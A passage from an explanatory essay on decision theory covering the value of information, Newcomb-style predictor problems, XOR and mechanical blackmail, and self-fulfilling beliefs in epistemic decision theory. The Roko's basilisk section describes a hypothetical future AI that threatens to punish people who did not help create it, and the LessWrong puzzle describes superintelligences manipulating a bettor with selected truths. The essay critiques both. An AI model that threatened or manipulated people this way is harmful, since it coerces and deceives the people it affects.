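Ahmed and Salow need two more premises to get from Conditionality to Good's theorem. The first, *Questions*, is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question the agent could have specified beforehand. The second, *Equivalence*, is that a rational agent who learns the answer and then chooses gets the same result as one who fixed in advance what to do for each answer. Ahmed and Salow argue that the unmarked clock is a counterexample to Questions, and that agents who give extra weight to avoiding risk violate Equivalence. They don't test the principle on predictors, but it is easy to apply to them.

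Suppose a machine will look into box B and follow the agent's instructions. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the instruction for a full box to be "take only B", and she is right 99% of the time. For a follower of EDT, the possible instructions are worth:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
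| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best instruction has the machine act on what is in box B. It is worth $10 more than taking only box B regardless, because the machine takes the $1,000 the one time in a hundred that the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty. If the agent looked for herself, she would take both boxes and expect $11,000. Conditionality therefore holds here, and Equivalence fails. Conditionality also gives good advice in Rain. If a machine watches the weather and the predictor reacts only to whether the agent looks, she can tell the machine to take the white box in any weather and still expect $1.

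Conditionality does worse in Middle Knowledge. Suppose a machine can read the note for the agent. Under CDT, "take white whatever the note says" is worth 50 cents and "take the box the note names" is worth 90 cents, so she gives the second instruction. Without the machine she would have picked a box and got $1, so she should pay to get rid of it. Ahmed and Salow's proof shows that the longer menu contains an act at least as good as any on the shorter one. It follows that she is better off choosing from the longer menu only if a menu is worth exactly as much as its best act. That assumption fails when someone has filled the boxes by predicting what she would do with the shorter menu. Conditionality holds in more cases than Good's theorem does, but it isn't the platitude Ahmed and Salow take it to be when a predictor is involved.

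### The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT never assign negative expected value to information. Their main example is the transparent Newcomb problem, which they take from Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full.

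Followers of CDT and EDT who see that both boxes are full take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so they nearly always find box B empty. A follower of EDT would pay not to see inside box B before choosing, because without looking they would take only that box and nearly always get $1,000,000.

A follower of FDT takes only box B when it is full, and unlike a follower of EDT, she doesn't need a machine to do so. She treats the sight of the million as an input to her decision procedure, rather than as a settled fact, and asks what would follow from each possible output for that input. If the output were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty, so she would probably never have seen the million. "Take both" is therefore worth $11,000 to her, while "take only B" is worth $990,010 if she would take both boxes on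 finding box B empty. She would expect $990,000 in the ordinary version of the problem, so seeing the contents is worth $10 to her.

The same structure appears in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money, while FDT tells her to pay. If she knows in the desert that she would keep the money, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

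If the driver is equally good at recognising people who will pay and people who won't, an agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who wouldn't pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The harmful truth is that the agent has reached the city. A follower of EDT would pay if she had to decide blindfolded, without knowing whether she was in the city or still in the desert, because paying would be a sign that she was safe.

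Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, though the two problems are equivalent. They suggest that people are responding to how the stories are told. The visible money is vivid in the box problem, while in the driver problem death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

Many people find it plainly irrational to leave the $1,000 when the agent can see the million and nothing she does can remove it. Wells describes an "insane theorist" who looks into box B and takes only that box even when it is empty. Such people would be richer on average than followers of EDT who pay not to look, but Wells attributes this to the opportunities the predictor gives them, not to any wisdom in their choices. A follower of FDT is less extreme because she takes both boxes when box B is empty, but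 the same criticism applies to her when it is full.

In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent who would take the $1,000 hardly ever gets the chance, since in 99 cases out of 100 she is looking at an empty box. They add that followers of CDT and EDT would both commit to leaving the $1,000 if they had enough warning. They argue that if it is rational to make that commitment, it should also be rational to act as though one had made it. Some causal decision theorists disagree, holding that an act can be worth committing to in advance and still be irrational for someone who hasn't committed to it.

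The value of information can't settle this disagreement. When a follower of EDT buys a blindfold, she is sensibly protecting herself from a choice she expects to make, so any fault must lie in that later choice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that their argument from information has force because followers of FDT end up with more money. One-boxers and two-boxers have always disagreed about whether ending up with more money is the right test.

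Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about information also needs qualifying. In Rain, a follower of FDT who looks out of the window can get at most $1 from a perfect predictor, whatever she does next. She can get $2 if she doesn't look, so she values looking at −$1. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this information isn't free, because the predictor in effect charges for it. But the claim fails altogether when the agent's utility depends on her beliefs. A good policy controls what she does with a piece of knowledge but can't stop her from having it. A follower of FDT who reads the plot summary of the crime novel gets 6 instead of 10, like anyone else.

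### Whether evidential decision theory commends the ostrich

In 1981 David Lewis objected that EDT favours acts for the good news they bring, even when they do nothing to make the news good, and so "commends the ostrich as rational". An agent who would pay $979,000 not to look into a box seems to fit that description. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Followers of FDT also take only box B, and they don't choose acts for their value as news. Paying not to look doesn't prove it either, because the payment stops the agent's later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad.

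They therefore construct a case in which the agent's payment affects only the news he receives. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they show him a light in each of two rounds, and they erase his memory of each round when it ends. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and with 10% probability if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is red in any later round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

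If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, this could be the second round. In that case, if he also saw red in the first round, he has rigged the light he now sees, so it gives him no new evidence. If he saw green in the first round, the two lights cancel out as evidence and his chance of torture is one half. Paying therefore lowers his credence, to about 0.867 in the version Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full. He pays at most $2 in total, so under EDT he should pay as long as torture would be worse for him than losing about $61.

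(In the full version, one light is bright and the other dim, in random order. This sidesteps a minority view on which learning something only about one's own place in time can't change one's credence about how a coin landed. On that view, paying makes no difference to John's credence in the original case.)

Paying can't change how the coin landed, and followers of CDT and FDT keep their dollar. The captors torture payers and non-payers equally often. Those who pay see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to add some false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming.

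John's utility doesn't include his fear. Even if it did, paying wouldn't reliably comfort him. A red light would frighten him slightly less and a green light would reassure him more, but he would see red more often. His average credence in torture would still be one half. As with the medical test, whether he felt better overall would depend on how his feelings varied with his credence.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the evidentialist Arif Ahmed would reply by reserving the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but say that the name matters less than the fact that John wastes his money.

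Another reply is to require *ratifiability*, meaning that an act must still look best on the assumption that the agent will do it. This would probably change EDT's verdict about John. Isaacs and Levinstein reject the requirement because in some problems it forbids every available act. The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a "tickle defence" for Newcomb's problem: the agent can feel her inclination before she acts, and once she takes it into account, the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. This defence doesn't help John, whose evidence depends on what he actually did in the other round. An evidentialist who won't add ratifiability seems to have to say that he should pay, which is much harder to defend than taking only box B.

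### Wells's argument from equal opportunity

Wells attacks the evidentialists' favourite argument, that one-boxers end up richer. He thinks it fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gives one-boxers better opportunities. A fair comparison needs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities, and he describes one in which followers of EDT do worse.

A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which looks like an easy choice. But a predictor has also set a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free, the light is on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the light is off. Otherwise the predictor tossed a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to choose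 without looking. If the predictor is perfect, the acts have these values for a follower of EDT:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, buying the box is a sign that the predictor expected her to buy it, in which case it must contain the cheque. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sign that it contains the invoice. She will therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off, though before she looks at the light she wants to take the box for free. The light violates the same condition as looking into box B. It is on with probability 3/4 if she takes the box for free and 1/4 if she buys it, so no single set of weights works for averaging the last two rows.

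A follower of EDT pays the $2,000, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both the same odds, so Wells concludes that the difference in their winnings reflects the quality of their decisions.

One reply is that followers of EDT lose only because they can't commit in advance. If they could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, they would do as well as anyone. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, so the inability to commit can't explain why they do better than followers of EDT.

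Isaacs and Levinstein share Wells's low opinion of EDT but reject his argument. They cite Ahmed for the objection that the two agents don't face the same decision problem, because they have different credences about what they will do later. The follower of EDT expects to buy the box if she looks. For her, looking is worth −$2,000 and paying the fee −$1,000, so she is right to pay. The objection does justify the fee, but the agents' expectations differ only because their theories recommend different acts once the light is visible, and Wells considers it irrational to buy the box at that point. His case is therefore better evidence against the later purchase than against the refusal to look.

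### Losing by being known to know

Knowledge can cost someone money even when nobody has unusual powers of prediction. Suppose a woman owns a sealed crate that is equally likely to contain goods worth $1,000 to her or nothing. In either case, it is worth $200 more to a buyer than to her, because he can use the crate itself. If neither of them knows what is inside, it is worth $500 to her and $700 to him. They split the difference, and she sells it for $600.

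Now suppose she opens the crate first and the buyer knows it. He realises that she would refuse $600 for a full crate, so any crate she offers at that price must be empty. He won't pay $1,000 either, since a crate of unknown contents is worth only $700 to him on average. She therefore keeps a full crate and sells an empty one for $100, halfway between its value to her and its value to him. On average she ends up with 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so looking has cost her $50.

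If she looks in secret, the buyer still offers $600. She sells the crate if it is empty and keeps it if it is full, which is worth 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $800 to her. The knowledge itself is worth $200, and she loses only when the buyer knows that she has it.

Bostrom's catalogue includes a *commitment hazard*, the risk that information will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. For example, the owner of a closed crate can credibly agree to sell its contents for $600 before she looks inside, because neither she nor the buyer knows what it contains. Once she has looked, the same promise is no longer credible. Like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the buyer works out how she would respond to what she saw, and he sets his offer accordingly.

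Unlike looking into box B, opening the crate in front of the buyer causes him to lower his offer. EDT and CDT therefore agree that the seller shouldn't open it. A seller who follows FDT could open it safely only if the buyer could tell that she would sell for $600 even after seeing $1,000 worth of goods inside. An ordinary buyer can't tell this, so she should leave the crate shut too.

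## The honest blackmailer who sends a true letter

The buyer of the crate could only react to what the seller had learned. A predictor who also decides what an agent learns has more power over her, even if he never lies.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes such a predictor in a problem called Evidential Blackmail. A computer program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal and may then send the program a message asking for $100 million.

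In the better-known version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *XOR blackmail*, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has $1,000,000 of termite damage. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

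- the house is sound, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will refuse to pay.

The blackmailer states this rule in the letter and asks for the money. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses the same letter as a counterexample to EDT.

### Why EDT pays and the others refuse

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. A follower of EDT who has read the letter reasons that if she pays, her house must be sound and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, the house must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is better news by $999,000, so she pays. She would pay any demand below $1,000,000 for the same reason.

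The predictor earns nothing from the letters he sends to people who refuse to pay, but his scheme would fail without them. If he wrote only to payers with sound houses, anyone who got the letter would know her house was sound and would keep her money.

A follower of CDT observes that paying can't get rid of termites. If her credence in termites after reading the letter is *t*, paying is worth −$1,000,000*t* − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000*t*. Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *t* is.

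A follower of FDT also refuses, treating the letter as she treated the sight of the million in the transparent box. The predictor predicted what her decision procedure would output on receiving the letter, so that output affects whether he writes to her, but it doesn't affect whether the house has termites. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares, then its director, describes this as a choice between two pairs of possible worlds. If she is a payer, the letter comes when the house is sound and doesn't come when it has termites. If she is a refuser, the reverse is true.

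Yudkowsky and Soares leave the probability of termites open. Taking it to be 1%, purely for illustration, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | Sound house (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

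The payer's policy costs her an extra $990 on average. The gap is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original problem. A program that would pay has an expected loss of 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

CDT and FDT recommend the same act here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think only FDT gives the right reason. Suppose a refuser has the letter and the termites, and someone asks her what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she answers that the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

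### Who gets the letter

Paying can look attractive because, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. Imagine 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, with termites in 1% of the houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and to the 100 refusers whose houses have termites. Among those who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

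But each group has exactly 100 infested houses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out that people's willingness to pay such blackmailers doesn't affect how often they have termites. The predictor sends no letter to the 100 payers who have termites or the 9,900 refusers who don't. Counting everyone, the payers lose $9.9 million more than the refusers, all of it in payments to the predictor.

The payers don't even get better information for their money. A woman who knows that she is a payer can infer that her house is sound if the letter comes, and that it has termites if it doesn't. A refuser who knows herself equally well can infer the opposite in each case.

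For a payer, the letter is true and welcome, but she would still be better off if the predictor knew that she burned his letters unread. Before any letter arrives, a follower of EDT should be willing to pay up to $990 to make this so, much as she would pay not to look into box B.

### Replies open to the evidentialist

An evidentialist can answer that, before the prediction is made, a sensible follower of EDT would commit herself to refusing. At that stage her commitment is no evidence about termites, and it saves her $990 on average. Followers of CDT need a similar commitment when Parfit's driver finds them in the desert, so needing one isn't a fault unique to EDT.

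But she has to commit before she reads the letter, because after that, binding herself to refuse would be terrible news. She also has to have foreseen that such a letter might come. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise this difficulty for *updateless decision theory*, a relative of FDT on which an agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed to doing. The advice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities later.

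Another reply concerns what the reader knows about her own disposition. The letter changes her credence in termites only if she thinks one act is more likely than the other. If she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, her credence is still 1% after she reads it. If she is 99% sure she will refuse, it rises to 50%. If she is certain she will refuse, it rises to 100%, and she has no credence conditional on paying, because she gives paying a probability of 0. EDT can't recommend an act she is certain she won't perform, so she keeps her money.

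Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this adequately defends EDT. If she has the slightest doubt that she will refuse, paying is again the right choice under EDT. They borrow the philosopher James Joyce's objection that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on someone else working out the best act and convincing the agent beforehand that she will choose it.

Eells's tickle defence looks more promising, since it relies on ordinary self-knowledge instead of certainty. In an earlier version of the *Damascus* paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) say the defence doesn't work against XOR blackmail. They are right if the predictor is infallible, because the letter then connects the termites with the act itself, and she can't break that connection by knowing her own inclinations. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help either, since paying still looks best on the assumption that she will pay.

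Suppose instead that the predictor is right only 99% of the time, about payers and refusers alike, and that the prior probability of termites is 1%. Without the tickle defence, EDT still recommends paying, because someone who pays expects to lose about $1,100, while someone who refuses has a 50% chance of termites and expects to lose $500,000. EDT recommends paying as long as he is right more than about 51.3% of the time. But if he bases his prediction on an inclination that she can feel and sometimes resists, she can infer from the letter that the house is sound if she feels inclined to pay, and that it has termites if she feels inclined to refuse. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000. The case is therefore immune to the tickle defence only if the predictor is infallible or relies on something about her that she can't detect.

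It is still unsettled how far this defence can go. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) concludes from another predictor problem that the tickle approach needs more work before it can fully reconcile EDT with CDT.

Evidentialists have a stronger objection to the smoking lesion than to XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion among people like the agent. In XOR blackmail the correlation comes from the predictor's rule, and it holds for any population he writes to. An evidentialist who escapes by questioning how the predictor makes his predictions still has to deal with the case of John, the prisoner who pays to rig a warning light, which involves no predictor.

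### Steering people with selected truths

The predictor in XOR blackmail tells no lies and does nothing to the house. He gets his money by working out how the owner would respond to a true statement, and making it only when the response suits him or his rule requires it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, more generally, a predictor who knows how an agent would respond to each thing he might tell her can control her by choosing what to say. For example, if she would stay in town after hearing a prediction that she will stay, and leave after hearing that she will leave, he can tell her whichever prediction he prefers and it will come true.

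They add that the agent chooses how she responds to what she is told. If she would always do the opposite of any prediction she heard, an accurate predictor could never tell her his prediction. She can therefore choose her responses so that the messages she receives do her the least harm, for example by refusing the termite letter's demand.

A puzzle posted on LessWrong applies the idea to an agent's beliefs as well as her money. She thinks two candidates are equally likely to win an election. A stranger offers her a bet that pays her $20 if candidate One wins and costs her $10 if candidate Two wins. Given her current credences, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $20 − 0.5 × $10 = $5. But the offer may itself be evidence about who will win, since people who offer large bets often have relevant information.

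The stranger is one of two superintelligences, both of which can predict her and the election. Omega mainly wants her money, and looks for a losing bet that she will accept. Omicron mainly wants her to believe something false about the result, and looks for a bet that she will turn down because the offer has changed her mind. If she would take the bet, Omega will offer it when candidate Two is going to win. If she would decline and become confident that Two will win, Omicron will offer it when candidate One is going to win.

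Her safest policy is to decline the bet and leave her credence at 50%. This is odd, because she would be turning down a bet that she thinks is worth $5. One reader pointed out that she would never be in that position if the predictors were good enough, because neither of them would gain anything by approaching her. But most people who offer bets are neither Omega nor Omicron, and someone who never learns from their offers throws away useful evidence.

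An agent who can't control how she updates is worse off. Neth's listener may not update properly on a manipulator's true statements, so she refuses to hear them, which is the only way she can protect herself.

Selecting truths also works less well on someone who knows how the sender selects them, because she can learn from his silence. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and the scoring gives Bob a reason to be honest. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob correctly infers that a hidden card is high and she loses $1, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. She therefore does better by committing to never show her card, even when it is low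 and showing it would help her.

### Threats

In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case isn't blackmail in the normal sense. The predictor didn't put the termites there, and he won't harm anyone who refuses. An ordinary blackmailer threatens to harm anyone who refuses. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post based on Yudkowsky's model of blackmail, describes a stranger who credibly commits to revealing a countess's affair unless she pays. She generally pays because of the threat, so he doesn't have to carry it out.

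A threat can't have that effect on someone who hasn't heard of it. Bostrom observes that a blackmailer can't succeed until his victim believes he has damaging information about her, so learning of the threat puts her in his power. This is another example of what Bostrom calls a commitment hazard. He compares it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't tell when to swerve, so his opponent has reason to give way.

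Yudkowsky and Soares combine a real threat with a predictor in a problem they call *mechanical blackmail*, adapted from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then notifies the victim.

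Here CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because once the program is running, the victim must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she runs the program. Followers of either theory would pay beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse. A follower of FDT refuses without such a commitment, so if the prediction is perfect, the blackmailer has no reason to threaten her and the follower loses nothing.

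With an imperfect predictor, refusing is riskier. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and mistakenly threatens a fraction *e* of people who wouldn't. Payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000 × *e* on average, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below one in a thousand. Refusing also doesn't deter a blackmailer who ignores predictions and threatens everyone.

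In a critique of FDT, Schwarz treats blackmail as a standard case in which a person would be better off being irrational. On this view, a reputation for refusing is useful, but that doesn't make it rational to lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000 once the program is running. This is the same dispute as the one over the transparent boxes.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that merely thinking about a possible future predictor could expose a person to its threats. It became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary creature whose look kills. The predictor is a powerful artificial intelligence that doesn't exist yet, and which would do so much good that it would want to have existed sooner. The argument runs roughly as follows:

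1. The AI can work out what people in its past knew and how they would have responded to incentives.
2. It adopts a policy of punishing people who knew that it might exist but didn't help to create it.
3. Someone who foresees the policy today has a reason to help, although the AI can't send her a message.
4. Punishing people who had never thought of the AI would be pointless, because the threat couldn't have influenced them.

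If all this is right, a person is safe until she hears the argument, and Bostrom's point about blackmail would apply to a blackmailer who doesn't exist yet.

The usual reply is that the AI gains nothing by threatening people who wouldn't give in, so a person who predictably refuses removes the incentive to threaten her, as in mechanical blackmail. She can adopt that policy after hearing the argument. Both the policy and the threat would matter only if the AI could predict her accurately.

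The argument also has weaknesses that mechanical blackmail doesn't share. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any earlier, so an AI that follows CDT has no reason to carry out the threat. An AI with a different decision theory might have a reason, but a person today can't examine it to find out whether it has adopted a policy of punishing people. The victim in mechanical blackmail receives a notice from a program that is already running, while a reader of Roko's post can only guess what one of many possible AIs would do. Another of those AIs might punish the people who gave in.

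A threat can frighten people even if no one would ever carry it out. The idea reportedly distressed some readers, and their distress was a psychological reaction hazard whether or not the argument was sound.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, condemned the post, deleted it, and banned discussion of the subject on the site for about five years. He later explained that he hadn't thought the argument was correct, but objected to someone publishing an idea that its author believed would endanger whoever read it. Many outsiders took the deletion as a sign that he and his colleagues thought the danger was real, and news of the ban spread the idea far beyond the forum. By 2014 the magazine *Slate* had published an article about it. Bostrom, writing in 2011 about secrets in general, warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because people infer that it must be important.

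## Beliefs that change the facts they are about

A belief can make itself true or false without any predictor. A person may clear a gap because he is sure he can, while someone equally strong who doubts himself may fall. Philosophers have studied cases like this by supposing that the agent cares only about how close her credences are to the truth.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, call the view behind this supposition accuracy-first epistemology. On this view, accuracy is the basic good for beliefs, and rules such as conditionalising are binding because they help people achieve it. *Epistemic decision theory* is the attempt to show this using ordinary decision theory, with credences in place of acts and accuracy in place of utility.

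The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. An agent with credence 0.8 in a truth has an inaccuracy of 0.2² = 0.04, and the same credence in a falsehood has an inaccuracy of 0.8² = 0.64. For several propositions, we add up the scores. (Some authors take the average instead, which ranks credences in the same order.)

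If a proposition has chance *p* of being true, an agent with credence *q* in it has an expected inaccuracy of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the matter is, and the second on how far her credence is from the chance. Normally her beliefs don't affect *p*, so she does best by setting *q* equal to *p*. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases in which *p* depends on *q*.

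### Leap and Promotion

In *Leap*, Bob is trying to find the courage to jump across a chasm. If he jumps with credence *x* that he will succeed, his chance of success is exactly *x*. Because his credence always matches the chance, the second term is zero and his expected inaccuracy is *x*(1 − *x*). This is 0.25 when *x* is 0.5 and decreases to 0 at either extreme, since he clears the chasm if he is certain that he will and falls if he is certain that he won't.

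Greaves had conflicting intuitions about this case. Only a credence of 0 or 1 guarantees a perfect match with the truth, but every credence matches the chance Bob has while he holds it, so it is hard to say what is wrong with a credence of 0.5.

In *Promotion*, belief works against itself. Alice's boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice is no good at pretending. If her credence that she will be promoted is *x*, her chance is 1 − *x*. Her expected inaccuracy is

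(1 − *x*)(1 − *x*)² + *x* × *x*² = 1 − 3*x* + 3*x*²,

which is lowest at *x* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At either extreme it is 1, because if she is sure of the promotion she won't get it, and if she is sure she won't get it she will. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, mentions a similar case from the television comedy *Arrested Development*. An out-of-work actor auditioning to play a frightened prisoner has a better chance of getting the part if he thinks he won't, because his fear will then be real.

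### The epistemic bribe

Greaves's hardest case is *Imps*. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − *x*/2. So each has a 1/2 chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that there is no child there.

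Her inaccuracy about the child in front of her is (1 − *x*)². The best she can do for each of the others is to match her credence to the chance, which leaves an expected inaccuracy of (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2). The total is

(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*².

If she believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and the total is 2.5, all of it from the ten children she can't predict. If she denies that the child is there, she makes one obvious mistake but becomes certain of ten truths, and the total is 1, all of it from the mistake. The total rises with *x* from 0 to 1, so denial is also better than anything in between.

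With *n* children in the summerhouse, believing what she sees gives a total of *n*/4 and denial still gives 1, so taking the bribe improves her total only if *n* is more than four. Under some accuracy measures other than the Brier score, taking the bribe wouldn't be better with ten children, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure, someone can construct a case in which taking a bribe gives the most accurate beliefs overall.

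Evidential and causal versions of epistemic decision theory both recommend that Emily deny there is a child in front of her. Her denial would cause the other children to come out, and it would also be evidence that they will, so the two theories use the same chances. They disagree if the children instead predicted her credence yesterday and have already decided what to do. Denial is still evidence that the ten children will come out, so EDT still recommends it. But it no longer affects them, so CDT treats it as a mistake that gains her nothing.

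That is little help to a defender of CDT, because in the original story the children respond to what Emily believes now. Many people think it would be irrational for her to deny that the child is there, no matter how many other true beliefs she gained by doing so. Her evidence that the child is there could hardly be better, and the behaviour of the ten children in the summerhouse doesn't affect that evidence.

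Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks any theory of this kind will have the same trouble. In ethics, a *teleological* theory starts from what is good and derives what people ought to do from how well their actions promote it. Such theories nearly always allow trading one good for another, often in ways that seem wrong. Berker argues that a teleological theory of belief, which starts from the value of true beliefs, must also allow trade-offs, including some that even its supporters aren't willing to accept. Ethicists have found ways to ban some trade-offs within a teleological theory, but he argues that none of these rescues the theory of belief.

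*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes one teleological answer, that people should follow their evidence because doing so gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. This is plausible as a generalisation about ordinary life, but it is false in Imps, where Emily reaches more of the truth by ignoring what she sees.

### Two ways to calculate expected accuracy

Before these cases appeared, several philosophers, including Greaves and David Wallace in a 2006 paper, had published proofs that conditionalising maximises expected accuracy. Carr argues that those proofs use a quantity that isn't expected accuracy in the usual sense, and that cases like Leap show the difference.

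In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that only self-doubt can stop her doing a handstand. The student's chance of success will equal whatever credence she now has in succeeding. Before hearing this, her credence in succeeding, conditional on what the teacher said being true, was 0.5. Conditionalising therefore requires her credence to be 0.5 now.

The expected inaccuracy of a credence of 1 depends on whether we let the facts respond to it. If she adopted that credence, she would certainly do the handstand, so its expected inaccuracy is 0. Both CDT and EDT would calculate it this way. The proofs instead keep her present credence of 0.5 in success fixed, which treats success and failure as equally likely whatever credence she adopts. A credence of 1 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, and conditionalising has the lowest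 expected inaccuracy.

Carr thinks this leaves epistemic decision theorists with a dilemma. If they let the facts respond to beliefs, they can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but they have to give up conditionalising and other attractive rules. If they keep the facts fixed, they can keep the rules, but they can no longer explain why anyone should follow them, because the agent is not maximising the accuracy they would actually get. Carr thinks they should keep the facts fixed and find a new explanation. Carr (2019) still held that the accuracy arguments for conditionalising succeed only if the facts are kept fixed.

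She also rejects Greaves's suggestion that only 0 and 1 are rational credences in a case like Leap. The student has no more reason to be certain of success than of failure, and learning that her confidence will justify itself doesn't help her decide how confident to be.

### Being in a state and getting into it

Konek and Levinstein try to escape the dilemma by distinguishing a *state* of belief from the *act* of adopting it. They think acts are good if they change the world for the better, while states of belief are good if they fit the world as it is.

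They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't fix by changing the list. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. A belief is like the detective's record. They say that even if God's belief that there is light caused there to be light, the belief would be valuable because it was true, not because of what it caused.

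On their view, taking the bribe is the best act for Emily if she cares only about accuracy, but it puts her in an irrational state, because she knows of another state that fits the world better. Once all the children are out, the most accurate credences would be 1 in every proposition, including the one about the child in front of her. If she tried to adopt those credences, she should expect half of the summerhouse children to stay in, and her expected inaccuracy would rise from 1 to 5. That rise counts against the act of changing her credences, but not against the state she would change to.

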